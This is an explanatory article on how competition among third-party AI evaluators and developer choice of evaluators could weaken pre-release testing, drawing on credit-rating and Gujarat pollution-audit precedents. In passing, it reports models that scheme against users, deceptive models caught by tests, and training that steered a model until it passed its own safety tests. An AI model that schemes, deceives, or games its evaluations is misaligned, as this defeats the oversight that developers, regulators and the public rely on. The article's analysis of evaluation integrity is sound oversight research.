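# Race to the bottom in AI evaluation quality, and efforts to prevent it

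## How competition can lower the quality of AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, or of the safety practices of the company that built it, called the developer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and also let some outside organisations test them, including the research groups METR and Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. An outside organisation that carries out an evaluation is called a third-party evaluator, regardless of who pays for the work.

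Third-party evaluators exist because developers have reasons to judge their own products favorably. But these evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything they need. The developer often chooses which evaluators to admit and sets the time and terms, and in a developer-pays arrangement it also pays the fee. An evaluator that is cheaper, quicker or less demanding than its rivals may therefore win work that a more careful one loses. If enough evaluators give way to that pressure, the quality of testing falls across the field, possibly without anyone outside noticing. Much of the writing on this danger concerns what could happen, and evidence that the conditions for a decline exist does not show that tests have become worse.

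### What an evaluation produces, and why outsiders cannot easily judge it

The parties to an AI evaluation want different things from it. A developer wants to learn about flaws that would embarrass it later, but it also wants to release on schedule and show customers a good report. An evaluator wants access to the next model, an income and a reputation for competence. Foundations and governments pay some evaluators so that they don't have to depend on developers' fees. Investors read the results when deciding where to put their money, and regulators look for evidence that would justify acting. The public bears much of the harm if a dangerous model passes, and it sees the least of how the test went.

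An evaluation usually produces a score on a set of tasks, or a statement that testers could or could not get a model to do something under stated conditions. The developer may quote this result in the model's system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Readers often have a broader question, such as whether the model is safe enough to release. How well the result answers that question depends on the evaluation's rigour, meaning how likely it is to find a serious problem that exists and to avoid reporting one that does not.

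Outsiders cannot easily tell how rigorous an evaluation was, because a clean result may mean either that the model has no serious flaw or that the test was too weak to find one. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the use of evaluations in regulation, lists the assumptions needed to rule out a weak test. Evaluators must have thought of the ways a model could cause harm, used test tasks that represent the real ones well, and drawn out the model's full ability. The paper concludes that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well.

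Even careful evaluators have limited skill and money. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators may have advantages over an attacker, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for dangerous tasks. They can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation state. So when testers report that they failed to obtain some dangerous behaviour, the result partly reflects their own skill and resources.

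Small technical choices make evaluations even harder to compare. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, notes that two runs of the same evaluation can differ in the exact model version, the prompt, the surrounding software or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are). Someone reading two summaries would have trouble telling whether one test was stricter or just configured differently. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raises another problem in discussing Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer the training. Nostalgebraist infers, though the card does not state, that Anthropic continued until the model passed most of the tests. If so, the final model was certain to pass most of them, and those results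 are weaker evidence than they seem.

A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, argues that many benchmarks (the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models) are poorly designed, and that non-specialists cannot tell which. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark scores as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot properly assess even after using it. Car repairs are a familiar example, because the driver knows that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

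### Four channels

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standard because others have done so or may do so. An evaluator can even cut back its work in anticipation of a rival that has not yet appeared. Developers add to the pressure through evaluator shopping, which means choosing the evaluator they expect to be most lenient, cheapest or quickest. They also compete with one another, so a company that holds a model back for two months of testing while a competitor takes two weeks may lose customers, even if it values the tests.

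Evaluators can compete on price, speed, the leniency of their findings, and the restrictions they accept on access or publication, and each can make evaluations less rigorous. Competition on price leaves less money for staff and repeated runs, and it favours ready-made tests over ones designed for the specific model. Competition on speed leaves testers less time to learn how a new model behaves and elicit its best performance. Developers can easily compare evaluators on price and speed before signing a contract.

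Leniency is less visible. An evaluator can be lenient in what it counts as serious, where it sets the threshold for failure, or how it words the summary, which may understate concerns raised in the body of the report. No evaluator advertises leniency, so developers have to infer it from past reports or conversations.

Finally, competition can lower quality through the terms evaluators accept. An evaluator may agree to see only the model's answers and not its internal workings, or may let the developer decide what the public reads. Even an honest and hard-working evaluator can then produce a result of little use to anyone else. Ho and Martin give an example from outside frontier testing. A law school with AI governance experts on its faculty licensed an AI platform and found that the terms prohibited any "test or review" of it. This was a product licence that no evaluator competed for, but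 it shows that a supplier can use a contract to prohibit scrutiny and that a capable institution can nearly miss the clause.

### An early version of the worry

People in AI safety have discussed how competition might affect evaluations since at least early 2023, when very few outside groups tested frontier models. One of them, ARC Evals, which later became METR, described itself on its website as a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI. It said it might one day certify companies that showed a commitment to safety before building or deploying their systems. In *Would more model evals teams be good?*, posted on LessWrong, Kidd (2023) asked whether more lenient groups would take a larger share of the market if several such groups emerged and competed for large technology companies as clients.

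Kidd imagined a world in which governments restrict the training and deployment of unevaluated models, so a company needs a certificate from an approved evaluator to go past a certain point. Companies would then have a reason to choose lenient evaluators, which grant certificates with less trouble. He contrasted this with a world in which companies buy evaluations as they buy penetration testing, where they pay security specialists to break into their own systems. These companies want to find flaws because a public failure would hurt their share price, so evaluators compete to find the most. Kidd suspected that this market might fail too, because the flaws that are easiest to find may have little to do with misaligned power-seeking, a model's tendency to pursue influence that nobody gave it. If that danger is rare and catastrophic, evaluators could become very good at finding ordinary bugs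 while their testing for the worst outcomes got worse.

According to LessWrong's *AI Evaluations* index, the question was posted on 25 February 2023 and received 20 points in readers' votes, compared with 233 for a post the following month about ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It drew three thoughtful answers. One respondent proposed sending evaluators a stream of unlabelled models, some with deliberately planted flaws, to see which evaluators miss them. The respondent also listed drawbacks. Someone would have to build seriously flawed models, which could end up in use through accident or malice. Evaluators in a small industry might guess which model is the real one. Training a flawed twin of every large model would double the cost, though adding flaws to a finished model by further training might be much cheaper.

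The same respondent suggested replacing fees with something like insurance. The developer would pay the evaluator, and the evaluator would pay back a much larger sum if it missed a flaw. That sum would have to stay well below the developer's loss from the failure, or the developer would profit from failing. The respondent conceded that the scheme would do nothing about existential risk, because nobody would be alive to collect the payment.

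Another answer argued that the field cannot avoid competition because a single evaluator would not be a stable arrangement. It said that rival teams have good reason to develop better methods, so the task is to design incentives that make the competition useful. A commenter added that credit raters had faced similarly misaligned incentives before the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

In *How evals might (or might not) prevent catastrophic risks from AI*, an essay posted on 7 February 2023, the pseudonymous forum member Orpheus16 (2023) describes a hopeful scenario in which leading developers sign up to a shared set of evaluations and a test catches a deceptive model in 2027. Orpheus16 then lists ways this could fail. One, given a probability of about 10%, is that a group with much less demanding evaluations or standards outcompetes the careful one. In the essay's example, a consulting firm with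 experience in fields such as biosecurity and nuclear energy offers developers its own standards. The developers adopt them because they trust the firm's record, and then have little interest in a second set that deals with catastrophic risk.

The 10% figure deserves less weight than later discussion of it might suggest. Orpheus16 called the numbers wild guesses and made each one conditional on the earlier steps having worked. The earlier steps carry a 25% chance that nobody develops useful evaluations and a 10% chance that developers refuse to adopt them, so the overall chance of failure at this step is a little under 7% (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1). The scenario is also not quite a race, because the consultants win on reputation and timing, with standards that focus on other things, and no evaluator lowers its own standards to keep a client. Orpheus16 added that people in the field seemed confident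 that it would not happen, perhaps because developers cared about extinction risk, because evaluators and developers were on good terms, and because few groups did this work. However, an evaluator's good terms with a developer could as easily be a reason for worry.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model with a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If an evaluator finds the flaw, the developer loses $50 million in repairs and lost business, but the flaw then does no harm. Each week of testing delays the release and costs the developer $2 million. A rigorous evaluator charges $1 million, takes eight weeks and finds 80% of flaws. A lenient one charges $0.3 million, takes two weeks and finds 30%. H is the share of the harm from a missed flaw that falls on the developer, such as through lawsuits and lost customers, in millions of dollars.

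| Developer's expected cost ($m) | Rigorous evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Delay | 8 × 2 = 16.0 | 2 × 2 = 4.0 |
| Flaws found | 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4.0 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5 |
| Flaws missed | 0.1 × 0.2 × H = 0.02H | 0.1 × 0.7 × H = 0.07H |
| Total | 21 + 0.02H | 5.8 + 0.07H |

The rigorous evaluator is cheaper for the developer only if 21 + 0.02H is less than 5.8 + 0.07H, which requires H to exceed 304. Suppose that a missed flaw would do $1 billion of harm in total, of which $200 million would fall on the developer. The developer's expected cost is then $25 million with the rigorous test and $19.8 million with the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one. The expected cost to society as a whole, including the developer, is $41 million with the rigorous test and $75.8 million with the lenient one. The developer's choice minimizes its own expected cost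 but ignores the $800 million of harm that other people would bear.

Before counting missed flaws, the rigorous test costs the developer $15.2 million more, of which $12 million comes from delay, $2.5 million from the higher chance of an unwelcome finding, and $0.7 million from the higher fee. To win this client back, the rigorous evaluator would have to save it $5.2 million, which it could not do even by waiving its entire fee. Shortening the test by a little over two and a half weeks would save enough, provided that the shorter test still found as many flaws. An evaluator under pressure has a strong incentive to believe that it would, so the developer's shopping around leads to a race among evaluators.

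Now suppose that both tests must last eight weeks. The lenient evaluator's total becomes 17.8 + 0.07H, and the value of H above which the rigorous test costs less falls from $304 million to $64 million. With H at $200 million, the lenient test now costs $31.8 million and the rigorous test $25 million, so the developer chooses the rigorous one. The rule changes the developer's choice without raising the penalty for a missed flaw, because the lenient test no longer saves time.

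In general, the threshold is the cost of a finding plus the ratio of the extra fee and delay costs to the extra chance of catching a flaw, here 50 + 12.7/0.05. Even if the two evaluators charged the same and took equally long, the developer would prefer the lenient one whenever being caught cost it more than the harm it would bear from an undetected flaw. The lenient evaluator is also more attractive when flaws are rarer. Reducing the flaw probability from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the threshold to $1.32 billion, which fits Kidd's suspicion that a market in bug-finding would neglect rare catastrophes.

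Under the insurance proposal, an evaluator that promised to pay the developer for every missed flaw would have to charge for that promise, and a lenient evaluator would have to charge more because it misses more. If the charge matched the risk, the developer would on average get the extra amount back later, so the comparison between 25 and 19.8 would not change. The scheme could expose hidden leniency, since a poor evaluator could no longer afford to charge a low price, but it would not change the harm to third parties.

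The numbers are arbitrary, and the problem disappears if H is changed to $400 million. The model also leaves out much, including false alarms and the possibility that a developer cares about the people its product might hurt.

### Reasons to doubt that a race will happen

Sceptics in effect assume that H is large. A developer whose model causes a public disaster may lose far more than the price of a long test, and a company that expects this will buy evaluations designed to find flaws, as penetration tests are. The argument is good for flaws that show up soon after release and that journalists can trace to one product. It weakens as the harm becomes slower or harder to attribute. It also weakens when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

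Reputation might also discipline evaluators, because approval from a firm known to miss flaws would reassure nobody and so have no buyers. But an informative record may take many evaluations to build. In the invented figures, the lenient evaluator misses a flaw in 7% of the models it tests, and the rigorous one in 2%. Even if every missed flaw came to light and everyone blamed the right evaluator, the lenient one would still have a spotless record after ten models almost half the time (0.93 to the tenth power is 0.48), while the rigorous one would have at least one visible failure about 18% of the time. Someone comparing their records could therefore rank them the wrong way round.

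Some evaluators charge developers no fee. Those funded by taxes or donations cannot lose revenue to a cheaper rival, so they don't have to compete on price. But price was the smallest item in the worked example, and these evaluators still need access to developers' models.

### Dependence without a fee

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* focuses on evaluators' need for access to AI models. Its author advises the campaign group ControlAI and wants a ban on superintelligent AI. The article names Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and says that developers decide whether and when evaluators get access to a model, and under what confidentiality terms. The author reports hearing from insiders that they cannot speak or act publicly against the developers without losing that access. The article adds that staff move between evaluators and developers, that the two groups share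 social circles, and that evaluators list the companies as partners on their websites.

The article makes two other complaints besides the one about independence. First, it argues that evaluations make sense only where a law requires outside audits and forces action on a bad result. It says that no such law exists and that evaluations draw money and talent away from the effort to pass one. Its author knew of no model that an external evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained. Second, it argues that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it is safe, whereas evaluations let work continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous.

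One reader pointed to the EU's AI Act and to statutes in California, New York, Texas and South Korea, and said that evaluators had often helped bring such rules about. These laws show that some regulation exists, but the article had made the narrower claim that no law requires independent audits and compels action on their results, which a list of AI laws does not settle. Other readers saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators can more easily require audits when auditors already exist and know how to do the work. On the revolving door, a critic replied that expertise is scarce in every regulated industry, including finance, and that people should judge evaluators by the decisions they have made or avoided, not by who once shared a house with whom. The author answered that associations are weaker evidence but hard to fake, whereas decisions are easy to hide.

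The same critic thought the fear of losing access was a much better point than the personal links. I agree, because that fear would put pressure on an evaluator of any background. However, the evidence for it is thin, consisting of secondhand remarks by unnamed people. If the remarks are accurate, they also show that concerns about access and publication can influence an evaluator that has no rivals, since the fear of exclusion is reason enough to stay quiet. More competition would add to the fear because the developer could then replace the evaluator.

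### The opposite worry: too much drama

Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators are rewarded for alarming results, whereas the danger discussed so far is that they find too little. He distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from propensity tests, which measure what it is likely to do. A finding that a model can scheme against its users or assist a cyberattack gets attention in the press and on social media. Whether the model does so in 1% or 50% of trials hardly changes the headline, so careful measurement of how often it happens gets little attention.

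Leicht argues that developers gain from this too. A company that wants investors to believe it is close to human-level AI doesn't much mind a report that its model is frighteningly capable. It can encourage such findings by choosing who gets access and which results appear in the system card. He thinks developers have done this very effectively.

Rigour includes not reporting problems that do not exist, so exaggerating a finding lowers quality just as missing one does. Both worries can apply to the same evaluator. Finding a frightening capability makes the product look impressive, while finding that the safeguards are weak, or that the model misbehaves in ordinary use, may delay the release. A developer choosing evaluators with this in mind would want ones that exaggerate capabilities and are lenient about faults. Leicht does not put it this way, and he offers observations and examples but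 no count of how often developers promoted one sort of result over the other.

He sees two further consequences. First, an alarming result is a poor basis for a legal threshold, because people who are worried conclude that the model schemed, while those who aren't conclude that the testers told it to. Second, when developers keep releasing models with alarming results and nothing happens, everyone learns to ignore the next one. He suggests that if OpenAI's model o1 does no great damage, opponents of regulation will cite the warnings about it as a reason to discount later ones. He would like evaluations to end in a recommendation, somewhere between "don't release this at all" and release without limits, so that people could check afterwards who had been right.

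Leicht is also concerned about evaluators' independence, but his concern is that the same philanthropic funders support both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluation. He wants evaluators to become more strictly commercial, with no stake in policy, and he wants governments and civil society to hire and direct them. The customer would then take into account the whole billion in the worked example.

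### How other actors respond to results

The journalists and investors Leicht describes are part of the mechanism, because their reactions determine which results benefit developers. Dave and colleagues try to map the whole feedback loop. In their account, developers adjust their training towards whatever the published tests reward. Customers rely on scores because they cannot check abilities themselves, and investors fund high scorers, which makes high scores even more valuable. Regulators cannot see true ability or customer satisfaction, so they act on scores, incidents and press coverage, and the press determines which scores and incidents get noticed.

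They turned the map into a computer simulation with six developers, one evaluator, four types of funder, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. In one version, language models make monthly decisions for the developers, funders and regulator over 40 rounds. In another, fixed rules make those decisions. The main measure is the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble what the benchmark measures. A large positive gap means that these customers get less than the score would lead them to expect.

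The experiment tested the effect of keeping an evaluator's questions and their weighting secret, a standard defence against developers who train for the test. When language models made the decisions, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks shrank the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three is a clinical reasoning test that mostly measures medical knowledge. The simulated developers had grown stronger in general reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it. The private version of the clinical test gave more credit for reasoning, so scores rose without any change in the models. Secrecy helps only if the hidden test is good, so an evaluator that adopts it may look stricter without becoming more accurate. However, the hidden weights were set by hand, and the experiment did not check whether any real benchmark behaves this way.

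In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the developer-pays problem, the evaluator is a company that charges for each submission. Developers may submit several times per round and keep the best score, and those who pay receive early information about new benchmarks. Repeated tries raise a score without improving the model, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. For ten tries with normally distributed noise, the expected gain is about one and a half standard deviations. In the two runs with language models, the average gap between score and satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008 in the simulation's units, as expected. The effect on market concentration in those two runs was the opposite of the effect in 30 runs under fixed rules, and Dave and colleagues treat neither result as established. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction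 of real markets. Because it has only one evaluator, with no reputation to protect, it can suggest how fee income affects a monopolist but cannot show whether lenient evaluators drive out rigorous ones.

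## Credit ratings and pollution audits as precedents

Companies chose and paid their own inspectors long before anyone tested AI models, and economists have measured the results in two such markets. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measure the pollution that factories emit. Researchers could check the ratings against whether borrowers defaulted, and the audits against a second team's samples from the same chimneys.

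### How ratings can mislead

A bond is a tradable loan, and the company or government that sells it is the issuer. Rating agencies grade bonds and issuers from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade and the rest as speculative grade, or junk. Regulations bar some insurers and other investors from holding junk, so a small rating change near that line can matter a great deal to an issuer.

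Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this worked only if customers did not pass the ratings on, and that the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, the company being rated pays and the agency publishes the rating for free. In 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the value of most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, an issuer would have paid $212,500 for a rating on a $500 million bond. Issuers want high ratings because they make borrowing cheaper, whereas investors deciding what to buy want accurate ones.

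Ratings shopping means approaching several agencies and publishing only the favourable ratings. In a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), summarised by Becker and Milbourn, more complex assets lead to more shopping and systematically bias the ratings that investors see. This can happen even if every agency is honest, because the most favourable of several noisy estimates tends to be too favourable, as with repeated benchmark submissions. If the errors are normally distributed, the published rating is too favourable by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two agencies and 0.85 with three. Honest agencies disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages than about a plain bond, so the standard deviation and the bias are both larger for the bundle.

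In the second model, by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (a 2009 working paper, published in 2012), the agencies themselves inflate ratings. An agency earns fees by pleasing issuers but risks its reputation if the bonds fail. Inflation becomes more tempting as more investors take ratings at face value. Competition makes the problem worse in both models because issuers have more opinions to choose from. In the second model, it also gives agencies less reason to protect their reputations.

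### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn looked for these effects in American corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had dominated that market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of the study period, 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in pipelines and air, water and road transport. This let Becker and Milbourn compare how Moody's and S&P responded in industries where competition had increased sharply and in those where it had barely changed.

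Their ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share (about 14 percentage points) went with a rise in S&P's ratings of firms equivalent to a one-step upgrade for one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its accounts. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

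Ratings were also less informative where Fitch had a larger share, which would not have happened if every rating had simply risen equally and every investor had known it. The link between ratings and bond yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share (the 75th percentile) than in industries where it had a small one (the 25th). Speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was large. These ratios are based on fewer than 200 defaults, and the result was only weakly significant in the most demanding version of the test.

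Ratings shopping probably did not cause this, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all publicly issued taxable corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but could not suppress a bad one from S&P or Moody's. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the more likely explanation. Accuracy costs an agency money now and brings in business later, so it is worth less to an agency that expects a rival to take some of that business. Mistakes also take a long time to show, since agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before repayment is due.

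Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no consistent relation between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profits. Firms that turned to Fitch tended to have worse ratings from the other two agencies, which would make the effect of competition look smaller. Default was also no harder to predict from company accounts in industries where Fitch had a large share. When Becker and Milbourn predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares alone, ratings again rose with competition, but the estimates varied so much that they warned against relying on the size of the effect.

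*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined this conclusion using the same measure of competition, and again tried to account for the possibility that Fitch's growth was not a cause. The effect may depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

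None of this measures how much competition contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The worst failures involved mortgage products, which Becker and Milbourn did not study, and Fitch had been strong in that market from early on. White notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that the US government sued S&P for fraud in 2013 over its ratings of mortgage-related bonds from 2004 to 2007.

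### A competitor with stricter standards

When S&P began rating insurance companies, A.M. Best had a monopoly in that market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2011) argue in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* that a monopolist puts companies of differing quality into the same grade, which gives a competitor a chance to enter. In an invented example, insurers with the same grade have between a 1% and a 3% chance of failing, and customers treat them all as having a 2% chance. The safest insurer then has a reason to pay for a second rating that the weaker ones could not get. In the model, the new agency targets the better-than-average companies in each grade and applies stricter standards.

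Doherty and colleagues tested the model on S&P's entry and, according to Becker and Milbourn, found that ratings became more informative. That finding depends on a particular model of what rating each insurer should have received. Competition did have a drawback for readers, because similar grades from two agencies may mean different risks, as Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008) point out in an earlier version of the paper.

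Who pays for the ratings does not explain the contrast with Fitch, because insurers also pay for their own. They pay between $5,000 and $1 million a year, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re in Claims Journal's *New Swiss Re Sigma Study Examines Ratings* (2003). A rating agency paid by the companies it rates can also be stricter than the state. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) finds that A.M. Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators do.

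A better explanation may be that S&P was the second agency in its market and Fitch the third. The first rival to a monopolist can sell distinctions that a coarse scale hides, while a third agency has less new information to offer. Another difference is that strong insurers wanted to stand out from weaker ones, whereas bond issuers near the junk line wanted to be rated above it. From July 2005, a widely used Lehman Brothers bond index classified bonds by the middle of three ratings instead of the lower of two, so a favourable rating from Fitch could settle a disagreement between the other agencies in the issuer's favour. However, a study that Becker and Milbourn cite found no sign that Fitch gave higher ratings at the junk line.

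The studies also measured different things. One looked at the newcomer's standards and the other at how the older agencies reacted, and both effects could occur in the same market. Becker and Milbourn mention a third case, stock analysts, where other researchers found that competition had good effects. Investors pay for analysts' advice indirectly, and short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. This suggests that competition does less harm when users pay for the advice and errors show quickly, but nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

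### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Strobl and Xia that better isolates the effect of the fee. It compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues went further and changed auditors' incentives in a randomised trial.

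Gujarat's High Court set up India's first third-party environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. A plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took measurements, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules included safeguards against the conflict of interest in having plants hire their own auditors. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

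The safeguards did not work, and careful auditors withdrew under price competition. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report on the trial, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consulting, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

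The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants took part in a reformed audit system while 240 stayed in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the audit.

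In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks to put all pollutants on a common scale. They averaged these gaps for water and for air, then averaged the two results to get a score. A score of zero meant perfect agreement, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

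Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning their auditors. The limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boilers, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of these plants, and readings over the limit for 7%. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

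The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. It did not eliminate them, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest people. (When the researchers compared these auditors' reports directly with back-checks, the difference was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out chance.)

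About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty control plants raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

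According to the companion report, the reform cost about $580 more per plant each year, of which $180 paid for back-checks. The researchers valued the pollution reduction at $7,275 per plant, using pollution charges from China and Colombia. They considered both the cost and benefit estimates too uncertain to establish a net benefit.

### What the trial can and cannot separate

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with central payment or back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

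Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, which gives some evidence of their effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling as plants cleaned up, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, while the control group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. The evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign bonuses at random, and the estimate depends on how they model the earlier trend. Back-checks may also have helped on their own, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately after one of their plants had been back-checked.

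In the trial, a firm working in both systems reported differently in each, even though its total income was the same whichever plant it was visiting. This rules out the idea that auditors simply needed more money.

A second experiment tested more frequent government inspections. According to preliminary results in the companion report, inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant per year. Citations for violations more than doubled, but costly penalties did not rise significantly. Pollution fell by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. More inspections barely changed what a polluter could expect to pay, which may explain the weak response.

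### Arthur Andersen and the American audit reforms

American accounting reforms addressed a different source of pressure, which arises when auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned large consulting fees from it, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen those fees as well as the audit fee. After Enron collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting scandal, critics blamed this arrangement for weakening the audit, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

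The act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and in 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, added rules restricting such work and requiring its disclosure. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that can decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the commission supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. The reforms reduced what auditors could lose by offending a client and increased the risk of punishment by a regulator, but the client still paid for the audit. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

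### What carries over to AI evaluation

| Inspection | Who pays | Can it proceed without the client's cooperation? | What can reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | Usually the issuer | Yes, using public accounts | Default, often years later |
| Ratings of mortgage products | The issuer | Often not, because the issuer can withhold data | Default or a later downgrade |
| Gujarat audits, old system | The plant | No | A second measurement, which was rare |
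| Gujarat audits, reformed system | A central pool | No, but the plant could not choose the auditor | A back-check within weeks |
| US company audits | The company | No | An investigation or the company's collapse |
| AI evaluation before release | Varies; sometimes the developer | No | A stronger test or an incident |

The same conflict of interest exists wherever an AI developer chooses or pays its evaluator. One of the warning signs from Gujarat, a price below the cost of doing the work, also applies. Anyone who knew an evaluator's fee and the cost of the necessary staff and computing could check for it. A low fee would not prove anything about an evaluator that also receives grants, but it would be a reason to ask who is covering the rest of the cost.

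Evaluating an AI model before release is more like rating mortgage products than rating corporate bonds. S&P can use public accounts to rate a company that refuses to pay, but an outside evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Developers therefore have more room to shop for a favorable evaluator than the companies Becker and Milbourn studied, and competition could do more damage than the two researchers measured. However, Gujarat's largest plants used engineering colleges as auditors, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that these colleges misreported less severely because most were non-profits with reputations to protect. The researchers had no data on those audits, so this is a guess, but the same may be true of some AI evaluators.

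The insurance case suggests that strictness may attract clients. A developer with unusually strong safeguards might pay for a hard test that its rivals would fail. But this works only if customers or regulators can tell a hard test from an easy one, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

Random assignment needs a pool of evaluators who can do roughly the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all taking standard measurements, whereas few groups can test frontier AI models, and they specialise in different dangers. A common fund could pay AI evaluators, but it would not solve this shortage of interchangeable ones. Gujarat's auditors were licensed, and licensing could also keep out incompetent AI evaluators, but developers would still be free to choose among the rest.

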